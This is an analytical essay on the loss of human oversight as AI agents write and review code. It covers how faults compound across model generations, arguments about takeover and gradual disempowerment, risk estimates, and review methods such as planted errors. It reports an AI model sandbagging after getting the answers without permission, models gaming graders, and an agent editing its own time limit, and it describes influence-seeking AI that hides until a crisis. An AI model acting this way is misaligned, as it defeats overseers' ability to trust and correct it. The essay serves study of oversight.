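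The study used an automated grader rather than a hurried person, and o3 is well behind current models. The versions studied also lacked the safety training that the released model had. So the study makes it more plausible that a model trained on Marta's approvals would aim for her approval, but it doesn't show that a model would learn which faults she tends to miss. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because a habit of working out what the grader wants helps in every task.

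The speed of this loop depends on how often a company retrains. Cursor's retraining cycle can take hours, though a change in users' habits would take longer to affect the data. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should train on approvals only if they also check them against an independent measure of oversight quality. A company could, for example, leave out approvals from reviewers who had just missed a planted fault, or wait several weeks to see whether a change caused problems before rewarding it. It could also replace human approvals with an AI grader, which isn't subject to fatigue, but the model might then learn to exploit the grader's blind spots.

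### When AI helps to build its successor

When AI writes the code used to train or test newer models, a fault that people miss can affect the next model, which then helps to build the one after it. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could "compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. Anthropic considers this one possibility, and models might instead find better ways to make their successors safe.

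A fault can pass from one model to the next without the AI intending it. Suppose an agent writes a test that expects the wrong refund total, and the developer uses this test to train a new agent. The new agent earns rewards for getting refunds wrong and later writes tests with the same mistake. Bodkin and colleagues point out that flaws in a trained model are costly to correct, because the company has to train the model again, and that the company may not be able to detect them at all.

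Passing on faults is not enough to make them compound. Suppose each generation adds *a* new undetected faults and keeps a share *h* of the old ones. The number then changes from one generation to the next as follows:

*F*ₙ₊₁ = *hF*ₙ + *a*

If *h* is below 1, the number of faults levels off at *a*/(1 − *h*). With ten new faults per generation, it levels off at 20 if people and tools remove half of the old faults each time, and at 100 if they remove a tenth. It grows without limit only if *h* is 1 or more, which could happen if old faults helped new ones to escape. A faulty safety test could do this by letting many problems through. Whether the number of faults stays manageable or keeps growing therefore depends largely on the tests, and nobody has good estimates of *a* or *h*.

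Tests can also fail because of how a model behaves in them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on a Claude Mythos model that gained access to the correct answers without permission. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Someone did check, but if nobody had noticed, people would have relied on a false result when they decided how to use the model or train the next one.

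The evidence therefore supports several links. AI does much of the building and testing, faults can enter trained models, and models sometimes behave in ways that make tests misleading. But there is no documented case in which people missed a fault in one model, the fault passed to its successor, and it then made oversight of the successor worse. Companies could have such a case without knowing it.

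One turn of this loop takes about as long as producing a new generation of models, which at Anthropic has recently taken months. To break the loop, at least some tests must come from people or systems that did not help build the model, and someone must understand those tests well enough to notice when they are wrong. Companies could also keep older models and training data to find out when a fault first appeared.

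### What restores checking

Other forces work against these loops and can stop them before all checking ends. If enough faults escape, some cause failures that people can see, and an organisation may respond by reviewing more carefully. In the illustration above, escaped defects rose from 4 to 60 per period. If one in 20 causes an outage, outages rise from one every five periods to three every period, which managers would find hard to ignore.

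Amazon may have responded in this way in March 2026, although the company disputes it. Its website and shopping app had gone down for nearly six hours, which Amazon blamed on a faulty software release. The Financial Times, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had asked staff to attend a normally optional meeting about recent failures and told them that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported that a briefing note described a "trend of incidents" and listed new uses of generative AI without fully established safeguards among the contributing factors.

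Amazon, however, told Fortune that only one of the incidents involved AI, that AI-written code caused none of them, and that it did not require senior approval for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). The case is therefore good evidence that Amazon's managers discussed AI as a possible cause, but weak evidence that the company restored human review. Requiring senior approval would, in any case, help only if the senior engineers had time to read the changes.

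The dispute also shows why people do not always resume checking after a failure. An outage usually has several causes, and managers may fix the immediate one without asking why nobody caught it. Some faults, such as a small error in every refund, never cause an outage. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, add that people trust a system more each time it works, and severe failures may be too rare to correct that trust. Agarwal and colleagues found a rise in human review across many projects, which may be more encouraging, but they did not establish the cause.

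Better tools can also help by raising *s*, the chance that a review catches a defect. But in the last row of the table, 40 defects would get through even if reviewers were perfect, because half of the 8,000 items go unread. A tool that checks every item would help more. However, if managers respond to a better tool by cutting human review again, they may lose much of the gain and restart the trust loop.

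Liability can restore checking before anything fails, because it makes skipping a review more expensive for whoever would have to pay. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that shallow review becomes rational even for someone who means to be careful when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Practitioners studied by Agarwal and colleagues said review improved when teams refused to accept "the AI did it" as an excuse.

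If Marta's company has to compensate customers for wrong refunds, its managers have a reason to give her more time for each review. If the company can blame Marta instead, she has a reason to read more carefully, but the managers can keep sending her more changes than she has time to read.

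## When does the loss become impossible to reverse, and could it be catastrophic?

Liability and outages lead organisations to restore checking only if they are still able to. Marta's managers could double her review time tomorrow, but after several years without practice she might not know what to look for, and the shop might no longer be able to run without its agents. A loss of oversight is reversible if people can detect that something is wrong, stop the system, run the work without it and withstand the consequences.

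### Four tests of reversibility

Faults can be hard to detect even when the evidence is available. Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers have the right information, can notice the relevant signs in it, and interpret those signs correctly. Suppose an agent's change makes the shop overpay slightly on foreign refunds. The bank records contain the discrepancy, but Marta has to spot it among thousands of payments and then recognise it as a fault rather than a swing in exchange rates.

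Marta can turn the agents off in a minute, but the code they have already changed keeps running, and the shop's suppliers may have built their own systems around that code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives people's dependence on a system as one reason an off switch may not be enough.

The team must then do the work itself. Before agents, the six engineers produced 12 pull requests a week. If bank rules, security fixes and new payment methods now require 20 a week, the team will fall behind by eight a week even if the engineers' skills are intact. OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer of 2026 showed that the company could stop one type of training, but not that its researchers could work without agents.

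Restoring human oversight usually costs more the longer a company waits. Suppose it would cost €100,000 today and €50,000 more for each year of delay, and the company could survive a loss of €300,000. The company then has four years to act. If the damage takes five years to appear, restoring oversight will cost €350,000, which the company cannot afford, although it will know how to stop the damage.

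A loss that one company could reverse may be irreversible if every company suffers it. Marta's employer could hire engineers from firms that still write code by hand. If no such firms remained, it would have to train replacements, which would take years and require teachers who still had the skill.

Sienicki and Sienicki define humanity's permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it. People could be alive and even prosperous in that state. Handing work to AI does not by itself cause permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

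### Is there a point below which oversight is empty?

Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight requires a minimum level of human understanding, which they call the *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*. In Bodkin and colleagues' summary, oversight declines as automation increases and becomes empty once understanding falls below that level. Marta would still approve changes, but nobody could tell from her approval whether they were sound. Lin and colleagues propose regularly checking what people understand without AI's help.

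Even a gradual decline in understanding can cross a threshold. In the earlier example, where a missed fault leads to 200 hours of extra work, review is worthwhile only while Marta catches more than half of the faults. If a missed fault led to 2,000 hours of extra work, catching just over 5% would be enough. But if a developer trains agents on her approvals, and she approves 30% of honest reports of failure, she has to catch more than 70% of faulty changes for the training to favour honesty. Marta can therefore catch enough faults for one purpose but too few for another, so the threshold can't be measured without first deciding what the oversight is for.

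Measuring understanding itself looks feasible. Bodkin and colleagues propose an oral examination in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to independent auditors without using AI. Together, they should know its design, code and process thoroughly and be familiar with its findings. They need to explain the resulting model's behavior only as far as the industry generally understands it, so a team could pass with full marks without being able to explain why its model behaves as it does.

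Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 examinations, which would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if one project in ten would fail (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). They also want the auditors to grade separately and agree at least 90% of the time. But they acknowledge that a pilot with no failures or gaps would be ambiguous, because the staff might understand their work well or the examination might be too easy.

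Even a reliable examination would not show where the threshold lies. To find it, researchers would have to give the same people work with planted faults and see whether those with lower scores are much worse at catching them. A precise pass mark could also be a poor measure of the risk. Bodkin and colleagues quote an AI researcher who says of red lines for automated research that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying risk.

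A team that falls below the threshold can still recover if it has time and someone to learn from. But people who no longer understand their work also have trouble noticing the loss.

### When measures replace what people want

The best-known arguments that such losses could end in catastrophe concern whole societies rather than single teams. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a gradual failure that begins with measurement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

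1. It is easier to train AI to improve something people can measure than something they can't. For example, reported crime is easier to reduce than crime itself, and persuading someone is easier to reward than helping them find out what is true.
2. Organisations that use such AI outperform those that don't, so its use spreads.
3. The measures track what people want at first, but come apart from it as AI gets better at improving them.
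4. People correct the measures when they notice a problem, but this gets harder as the work becomes more complex and AI gets better at influencing what people notice.
5. Human judgement eventually has little effect on where society is heading, although the figures look good.

The third premise needs more support than it may seem to, because inaccurate measures alone don't make things worse. Suppose an agent scores possible projects, and each score is the project's real value plus an unrelated error, where value and error follow the same bell curve. If Marta's team picks the top scorer from 1,000 projects instead of ten, half of the improvement in the score is error, but the other half is real, and the chosen project is on average about twice as good. The outcome gets worse only if the most effective ways to raise the score do harm, as when an agent reduces complaints by hiding the complaints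 form.

AI sometimes finds such tricks, as Anthropic's research agents did, but in that case the researchers noticed. Christiano's argument therefore depends most on the fourth premise, that people will gradually lose the ability to notice and correct such problems.

Oversight is hard to measure. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers largely judge agents by task outcomes such as speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. If companies improve what they measure, oversight quality could be among the first things they sacrifice.

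Christiano also describes a more sudden failure. Training may produce some AI systems that seek influence, because seeking it helps them perform well on many tasks. These systems behave well as long as that keeps them in use, so ordinary tests don't expose them. During a war, a cyberattack or some other crisis, many of them stop cooperating at about the same time, and people depend on them too heavily to recover.

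### When institutions no longer need people

People could also lose influence without any AI system seeking it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Workers can strike, and a government that relies on taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens productive and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from taxes on AI profits instead, it would have much less reason to represent them.

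The argument has six steps:

1. Large institutions now serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them in line deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the institutions depend on human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful outcomes, AI pursues those rewards more effectively than people did.
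5. Each loss makes others more likely. Companies that earn more from AI, for instance, can spend more on shaping the laws that govern it.
6. People end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, about 60% of US national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while workers' share falls from 60% to 6%. Workers then earn as much in total as before, but their spending has far less influence on what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment* and note that rapid growth could hide it.

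*Absolute disempowerment* means people struggle to meet their needs in a rich economy, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. If people spend half their income on housing and energy and the price of both triples, their old standard of living would cost twice what they earn.

People could also receive income from shares or state benefits. Pensioners already live on income they do not currently work for, and they keep their vote and legal rights. But they live in societies that depend on other people's work, so they are weak evidence of how well rights would hold up if almost nobody's work were needed. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the importance of that dependence is hard to judge because we have never seen institutions without it, which also makes their own argument hard to prove.

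Marta's team faces much of the pressure they describe, such as competition from rivals that check less. They add that people stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. Their larger claim is that governments and the public would be unable to correct this, because the companies would gain influence over them as well.

### Which steps need misaligned AI?

An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that the people responsible for it did not intend. The arguments rely on misalignment to different degrees:

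| Step | Does it need misaligned AI? |
|---|---|
| AI improves measures at the expense of what people want | Yes, but only in the sense that AI pursues what people measured instead of what they meant |
| AI systems seek influence and conceal it | Yes |
| Institutions stop depending on human work | No, because obedient AI can replace people too |
| Institutions use AI against people's interests | No, because the AI may be doing exactly what its owner asked |
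| People cannot regain their influence | No, though misaligned AI could actively prevent them |

A company could therefore prove that its models never deceive anyone and still contribute to gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for doing so. Conversely, keeping people employed would do little to stop an influence-seeking system that had already gained control of important infrastructure.

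Each step needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about existential risk in general, and warn that even a growing gap between what AI can do and what people can control doesn't establish that control has become inadequate. The evidence from software teams is mainly about the early steps, in which people delegate more and check less. It is of little help in judging whether governments would stop representing their citizens or people would be unable to restore their influence.

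### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, Jedlička argues that people would be unlikely to go along with such a decline. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the main force in history and include only the feedback that makes matters worse. In his reading, the society they describe slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies reflect on what is happening to them, form movements, pass laws and sometimes reverse course.

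Jedlička borrows a metaphor from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People's expectations can also alter events before a technology arrives. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, for example, they withdraw their money and it fails. Jedlička therefore expects the approach of very advanced AI to provoke sudden social conflict, which could change the course of AI development or send countries in different directions.

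Kulveit and colleagues have a partial reply. They hypothesize that AI would take away people's power to refuse to work, which those resisting an unwanted change could often use in the past. Resistance would then have to come early, while employers and governments still needed people. Some of Jedlička's own mechanisms make change harder to undo, so his critique makes a smooth decline less likely but doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

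Recent events support both sides. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some training after a series of incidents with misaligned models, which is the kind of corrective feedback Jedlička finds missing. Yet Anthropic's development sped up even though its chief executive had called for a slowdown, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

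Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan raise a different doubt in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the speed of that transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, most institutions will have years to adapt, and people will keep the work that is hardest to check.

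Software development is a partial counterexample, since Anthropic handed most of its code-writing to Claude in about 15 months. But software is unusually easy to test, and AI companies are unusually keen to use their own products, so hospitals and courts may well take much longer to make a similar shift.

Slow adoption weakens some arguments more than others. A takeover might require rapid change only inside a few AI companies. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require rapid change, and a decline over thirty years could be harder to notice than one over three. But more time helps if people use it to strengthen their institutions, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend.

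### Would well-aligned AI need close oversight?

Some people think close oversight will become unnecessary if AI is aligned well enough. If an agent reliably does what Marta would want after careful thought, her review takes an hour and changes nothing. Aghion and Tirole's model supports this up to a point, because in it a manager can do better by relying on a well-informed subordinate whose preferences are close enough to her own.

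It is difficult to know whether the agent is that good. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or taught them to do well on the tests. People would therefore need to maintain good oversight until they had established that they could relax it. They would also have to keep checking new models, because evidence about one version may not hold for the next.

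It also matters whose wishes the AI follows. An agent that serves Marta's employer perfectly might make subscriptions very hard to cancel, and customers would gain nothing from its alignment with the company. An AI system that cared about everyone affected might refuse to do this, or help customers defend their interests. Such a system would address much of the gradual disempowerment argument, but companies and governments would have to choose to build and use it even when a more obedient one served them better.

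Good alignment reduces how much routine checking people need to do. It is a weaker reason to give up the ability to stop a system or manage without it, because people would need that ability most if they had misjudged the alignment.

### How high is the risk now?

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low", up from "very low" in its previous rating (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

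METR agreed with the rating but was much less satisfied with the argument for it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

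METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Some examples that appeared only in the internal version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than readers of the public version would conclude.

If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough, that reassurance ends once they are. In June, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced AI research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. But METR's tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities.

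In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR's main reason for calling the risk low, that the models' capabilities are limited, is therefore becoming weaker and harder to check.

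Christiano's current warning is far more alarming. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he began a lecture in Toronto in November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals, determine what happens on Earth, and are as hard for anyone to stop as the US military would be for one person. Humanity would then be unable to stop them.

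He has also given numbers:

| Event | Period | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes able to overthrow the government, if development doesn't slow | One year | 1 in 3 |
| AI takeover | One year | About 10% |
| AI takeover, if AI companies take no proactive steps | Three years | Near 50% |

The estimates come, in order, from Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*; Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*; and EconoTimes (2026), *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*. The two one-year figures are compatible, since an AI system could be able to take over without doing so. A steady risk of 10% a year would come to only 27% over three years. To reach 50%, the combined risk in the second and third years would have to be about 44%, assuming no takeover in the first, so Christiano seems to expect the danger to grow quickly if companies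 don't act.

His reasons resemble those he gave in 2019. Training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and the models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano told Patel that better graders should help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people, under human control. The hope is that AI systems will solve this problem themselves while they rapidly improve one another, which is also when people would have the least time to check their work.

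Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he spoke to Patel as a private citizen. He has worked on alignment for years, but his percentages are personal judgements that nobody can derive from a measured rate. METR's assessment also relies on judgement, but it concerns the models of July 2026 rather than those of the next three years, so it and Christiano's estimates could both be right. Cotra argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for a few months, because nobody knows whether AI-driven research will suddenly produce much more capable systems.

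### What each view would lead us to expect

The expectations in this table are inferences from the arguments:

| View | Expected if it is right | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues: risk is low mainly because capability is limited | Models still need help with projects lasting weeks, and their misbehaviour is mostly clumsy | A model with the same limits causes severe harm, or alignment keeps far more capable models safe |
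| Christiano: takeover is a serious risk within three years | Better models game their graders more subtly, and fixes stop working | Better models game less, even when they can't recognise a test |
| Kulveit and colleagues: people gradually lose influence | Workers' share of income falls, and governments pay less attention to voters | People keep their political influence even where AI does most of the work |
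| Kapoor and colleagues: organisations set the pace | AI improves much faster than most workplaces change | Many kinds of organisation hand over important decisions soon after AI can make them |
| Jedlička: social conflict redirects AI | Protests and laws reverse some uses of AI, and countries diverge | AI spreads in much the same way everywhere, with little effective resistance |

Some of this evidence will be ambiguous, because a fall in detected misbehaviour could mean that models have become safer or that they hide misbehaviour better. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations of its assessment, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow.

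A few years without a catastrophe would also be only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose someone considers two estimates of the chance of a takeover within three years, 50% and 1%, and thinks each is equally likely to be right. After three years without a takeover, they should still give the 50% estimate about a one in three chance of being right. If a takeover does happen, it will be too late to use that evidence to prevent it.

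Marta's team could get evidence about reversibility much sooner by switching off its agents for a week to see which work stops, which faults the engineers can diagnose and how much the week costs. A week is too short to reveal every form of dependence, but if the shop can't operate that long without the agents, the managers will find out while they can still hire and train people.

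## How can review be organised so that people still catch errors?

If Marta's team worked without agents for a week, her managers would learn what the team can still do by itself. For the rest of the year, they need a form of review that suits people with limited time, attention and skill. Mitchell and colleagues compiled more than 20 methods, mostly from research on automation and on how people use computers, and recommend combining several. Some, such as enforced breaks and planted errors, keep working even when a reviewer's judgement has worsened.

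The inventory proposes these methods but does not test them on people who supervise agents. The strength of the evidence varies by method. Researchers have tested having people form their own view before seeing AI advice, and they have tested a version of rotation with older automation. Airports have long used planted errors. The support for approving plans and for separating reviewers from those who gain by approval is mostly indirect.

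### Fewer and larger decisions

Constant approval prompts wear people out, and many concern details that people can't judge. One remedy is to ask less often and about larger pieces of work. Mitchell and colleagues describe batch review, in which an agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents it all together. Suppose the split-payment feature would produce 60 prompts that each take ten seconds to read. Marta could instead spend those ten minutes on the agent's plan and then review the finished feature once. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, which suggests that people engage more with plans.

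But an agent may not follow the plan. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests agents. (Passi also co-wrote the inventory, so the two sources are not independent.) One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to stand for the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps. A reviewer who had only approved the right plan and checked the final number would have missed it.

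Reviewing by risk means giving the most time to the changes that could do the most harm. Marta's team has 20 hours a week to review 40 changes. If eight changes touch payments, refunds or customer data, the team could spend two hours on each and use the other four hours to read four of the remaining 32, chosen at random. The random sample would show whether the changes classed as low-risk are low-risk. The team should sort changes by the files they touch rather than by the agent's labels, because an agent may label a risky change "clean-up".

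Reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to what they should read. In the grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants preferred some other approaches over checking every test. These included looking for the AI's known weaknesses and making sure borderline cases were fair, but also concentrating on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

Hard limits prevent some actions, so they don't depend on anyone's attention. Passi and Singh suggest restricting which folders and outside services an agent can reach, and capping its computing time. The agent must not be able to change these limits. When Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist" in 2024, some experiments ran past a time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Marta's team should protect the refund code with access rights that the agent can't alter, rather than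 with an instruction to leave it alone. Limits also block some useful work, and they cover only the dangers that someone foresaw.

### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

People tend to accept an answer they have already seen. Marta could counter this by writing down what a change should do before she opens it. For the "clean-up" of currency rounding, she might write "no refund total should change". Any altered total would then stand out, and the team could later compare her notes with what happened.

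The best-known evidence comes from an online experiment that Mitchell and colleagues cite. The researchers analysed results from 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw them. The last column combines these three designs:

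| Result | No AI | AI's answer shown at once | Answer delayed or on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The delay helped people resist the AI's mistakes, though they still did much worse than people without AI on questions the AI got wrong. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports making people stop and think but doesn't show that deciding first is the best way to do it.

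Overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that people in the delayed designs did about five percentage points worse when the AI was right, which offset most of the gain. For Marta, however, a missed fault wastes far more time than a needless objection. Nobody has shown that the same effects hold for code, but suppose they do. If one change in 100 is faulty and a missed fault leads to 200 hours of extra work, raising the catch rate by 19 percentage points saves an average of 38 hours per 100 changes. Five needless objections might take up five hours, and spending five minutes writing down a view on each change would add about eight more.

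Users may not accept the method, though. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, and they found the delayed designs more complex. The people who most enjoy hard thinking benefited most from the delay, but they preferred the simpler designs. It makes more sense for Marta's team to require the step only for risky changes. If the step is optional, the people it helps most may be the first to skip it, and if it is required for all 40 changes, Marta may start writing "looks fine" every time.

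The experiment took about 15 minutes and involved a task with no serious consequences. It doesn't show whether the benefit would last through months of review.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

To find out how many faults its reviewers miss, which ordinary records don't show, a team can plant known faults and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security already does this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted them.

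Suppose a colleague plants 20 faults among Marta's reviews in a month and she catches six. Her estimated catch rate is 6/20, or 30%. Chance has a large effect on so small a sample, so the colleague also calculates a 95% interval. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.3, *n* = 20 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from roughly 15% to 52%. Marta probably misses at least half of such faults, but the test can't show much more than that. If she caught 60 of 200, the interval would narrow to between 24% and 37%. Testing her on 200 faults at 20 a month would take ten months, and her skill might change in that time.

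The team can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real faults escape. If Marta found 12 real faults in the same month, a 30% catch rate implies that there were about 40 in total and that about 28 escaped. The two ends of the interval give estimates of 11 and 68 escaped faults.

This estimate works only if planted faults are about as hard to catch as real ones. Suppose the colleague plants obvious mistakes, such as reversed signs, and Marta catches 18 of 20. Her 12 real finds would then suggest that only about one real fault had escaped. But if agents' real mistakes are mostly misunderstandings of what the customer wanted, and she catches 30% of those, the number that escaped is still about 28. The colleague can make the planted faults more realistic by copying ones that got past earlier reviews and recreating them elsewhere in the program.

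The planted faults also need to be rare, because people look harder when they expect to find something. If every fifth change contains one, Marta's catch rate will probably be higher than in an ordinary week. But it takes longer to estimate her catch rate precisely when they are rare. She must not be able to recognise planted faults by their author or timing, and someone has to remove the ones she misses before they reach customers.

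Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss a planted error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers may use the results to judge staff, and that people may try to improve their scores instead of their reviewing. Anthropic's test with a dangerous command showed that planting errors can expose weak review of agents' work, but it did not examine whether doing so regularly makes reviewers better.

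### Rotation and regular work without AI

Rotation moves people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI, mainly to prevent fatigue and complacency. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people in a flight simulator took over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes. After handing it back, they noticed more of the automation's failures. This result supports using short spells of manual work to restore attention, but the sessions were too short to show whether such spells preserve skill over the years.

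Regular work without AI is meant to preserve that skill, but it takes a lot of extra time when the AI is fast. If agents make writing code eight times as fast, an engineer who writes by hand for four hours a week could do the same work with agents in half an hour, so she loses three and a half hours. Across Marta's team of six, that comes to 21 hours a week, slightly more than the team spends on review.

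The team can limit the time that practice takes by choosing which skills to practise. Marta needs to diagnose wrong refunds more than she needs to type quickly, so she could spend two hours a week tracing real faults in the billing program without AI. Easy exercises would take as long but prepare her less well for an emergency. Rotating people too often can also leave nobody who knows the billing program well.

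### Separating the reviewer from whoever gains

Attention and skill help little if a reviewer has a reason not to object. Mitchell and colleagues propose that the person who oversees an agent should not benefit from the output they approve. They also want employers to replace targets that reward volume with rewards for careful review. On Marta's team, an engineer with no stake in the split-payment launch would review it, and Marta's bonus would no longer depend on the number of features.

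A separate reviewer knows less about what the change is for than the engineer who gave the agent its task, and may see only that the code runs. The team could address this by having the engineer write down the purpose of the change and having the reviewer check the code against it.

Reviewers who are formally separate can still lack independence. If two engineers always review each other's work, each has a reason to be lenient. A separate review department may face the same pressure if managers judge it by how quickly it clears the queue. Passi and Singh therefore advise organisations to assign oversight only when they also provide the time, training, expertise and authority it requires. They base this on fieldwork and earlier research, not on a trial comparing separate reviewers with the people who gave agents their tasks.

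### Machine-checked proof

All these methods help people use limited reading time well, but formal proofs let mathematicians read much less. No researcher can personally verify every result, and formal proofs can relieve this problem, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking.

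Lean is the most popular proof-checking software among mathematicians. People or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs as code, which a small trusted core, or *kernel*, checks. Other programs can check the same proof independently (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). If mathematicians trust the checker, they can know that a proof is valid without reading it or trusting the AI that wrote it. They still have to make sure that the statement means what they intended.

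This saves a lot of reading. According to Hales, people spent about 20 work-years on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. At Marta's speed of 300 lines an hour, one person would need more than 21 working years to read it.

OpenAI's release of new mathematics in October 2026 shows both the value of checking proofs in Lean and the work this leaves for people. The company published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased model. About 45% came with Lean code, and OpenAI promised to add more in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws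 three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code, and Lean would reject a proof that depended on such an error.

Lean can't check whether a statement is the one its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. This is false in Lean, which counts zero as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though nobody could prove it. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is harder to notice, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

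Some of OpenAI's Lean code proves less than the paper it accompanies. Xena reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In one paper, the model offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who knew only that the paper comes with Lean code might think the computer had checked the main result.

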